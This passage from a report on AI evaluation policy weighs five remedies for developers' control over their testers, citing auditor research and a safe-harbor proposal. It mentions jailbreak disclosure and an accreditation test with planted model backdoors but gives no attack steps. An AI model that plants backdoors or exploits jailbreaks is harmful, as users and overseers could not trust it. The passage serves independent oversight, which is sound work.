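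A rival developer acting as the evaluator would have similar skills and equipment. The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies came close to agreeing to test each other's models. Rivals have little reason to be lenient with each other, though two companies that test each other regularly might find it convenient.

### Remedies for dependence

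Five remedies shift some of the developer's control to somebody else. The table shows how each would typically work.

| Remedy | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The fund | All developers together | Depends on the fund's rules |
| Publication rights | The developer | The developer | Nobody, after a delay for repairs |
| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | The researchers themselves | The researchers or their funders | Nobody |
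| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | The government |
| Accreditation | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Often the developer |

The best evidence for a common fund comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that instead assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. With these changes, they reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

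The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment may not explain the whole improvement. Smoke measurements are also easier to recheck than robustness tests. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but if a second team breaks a model, that doesn't show the first team was dishonest, because the second may just have thought of a better attack.

Publication rights are probably the easiest remedy to adopt because they need no new institution, but they don't help an evaluator whom the developer never invites. They work best if the contract treats delaying a report separately from blocking it. A developer has a good case for a few weeks to fix a jailbreak before attackers read about it, but a much weaker one for blocking the report. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar distinction. Transluce tells developers in advance about security flaws such as universal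 jailbreaks, but aims to preserve its freedom to publish.

Uninvited researchers choose their own targets and questions, but a company can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to do either to good-faith safety researchers. Companies would then have to distinguish a researcher who tries a thousand jailbreaks from a criminal doing the same, which is difficult. The protection also brings no extra access, so these researchers can find jailbreaks but would struggle to find a backdoor.

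A government can pay for tests without asking the developer and can require access to the model by law, but AISI and CAISI still depend on voluntary agreements. Governments also have their own interests, as the reported White House request to keep new models from AISI suggests. A ministry that wants to use a model or help a national champion isn't a neutral judge of it.

Accreditation does more for auditors' competence than for their independence, since the client can still pick the most lenient accredited firm. California's planned register of auditors will be more useful if applicants have to show that they can find weaknesses. An accrediting body could give each applicant 30 models, half with backdoors planted by someone else, and publish how many backdoors the applicant finds and how many clean models it wrongly flags.
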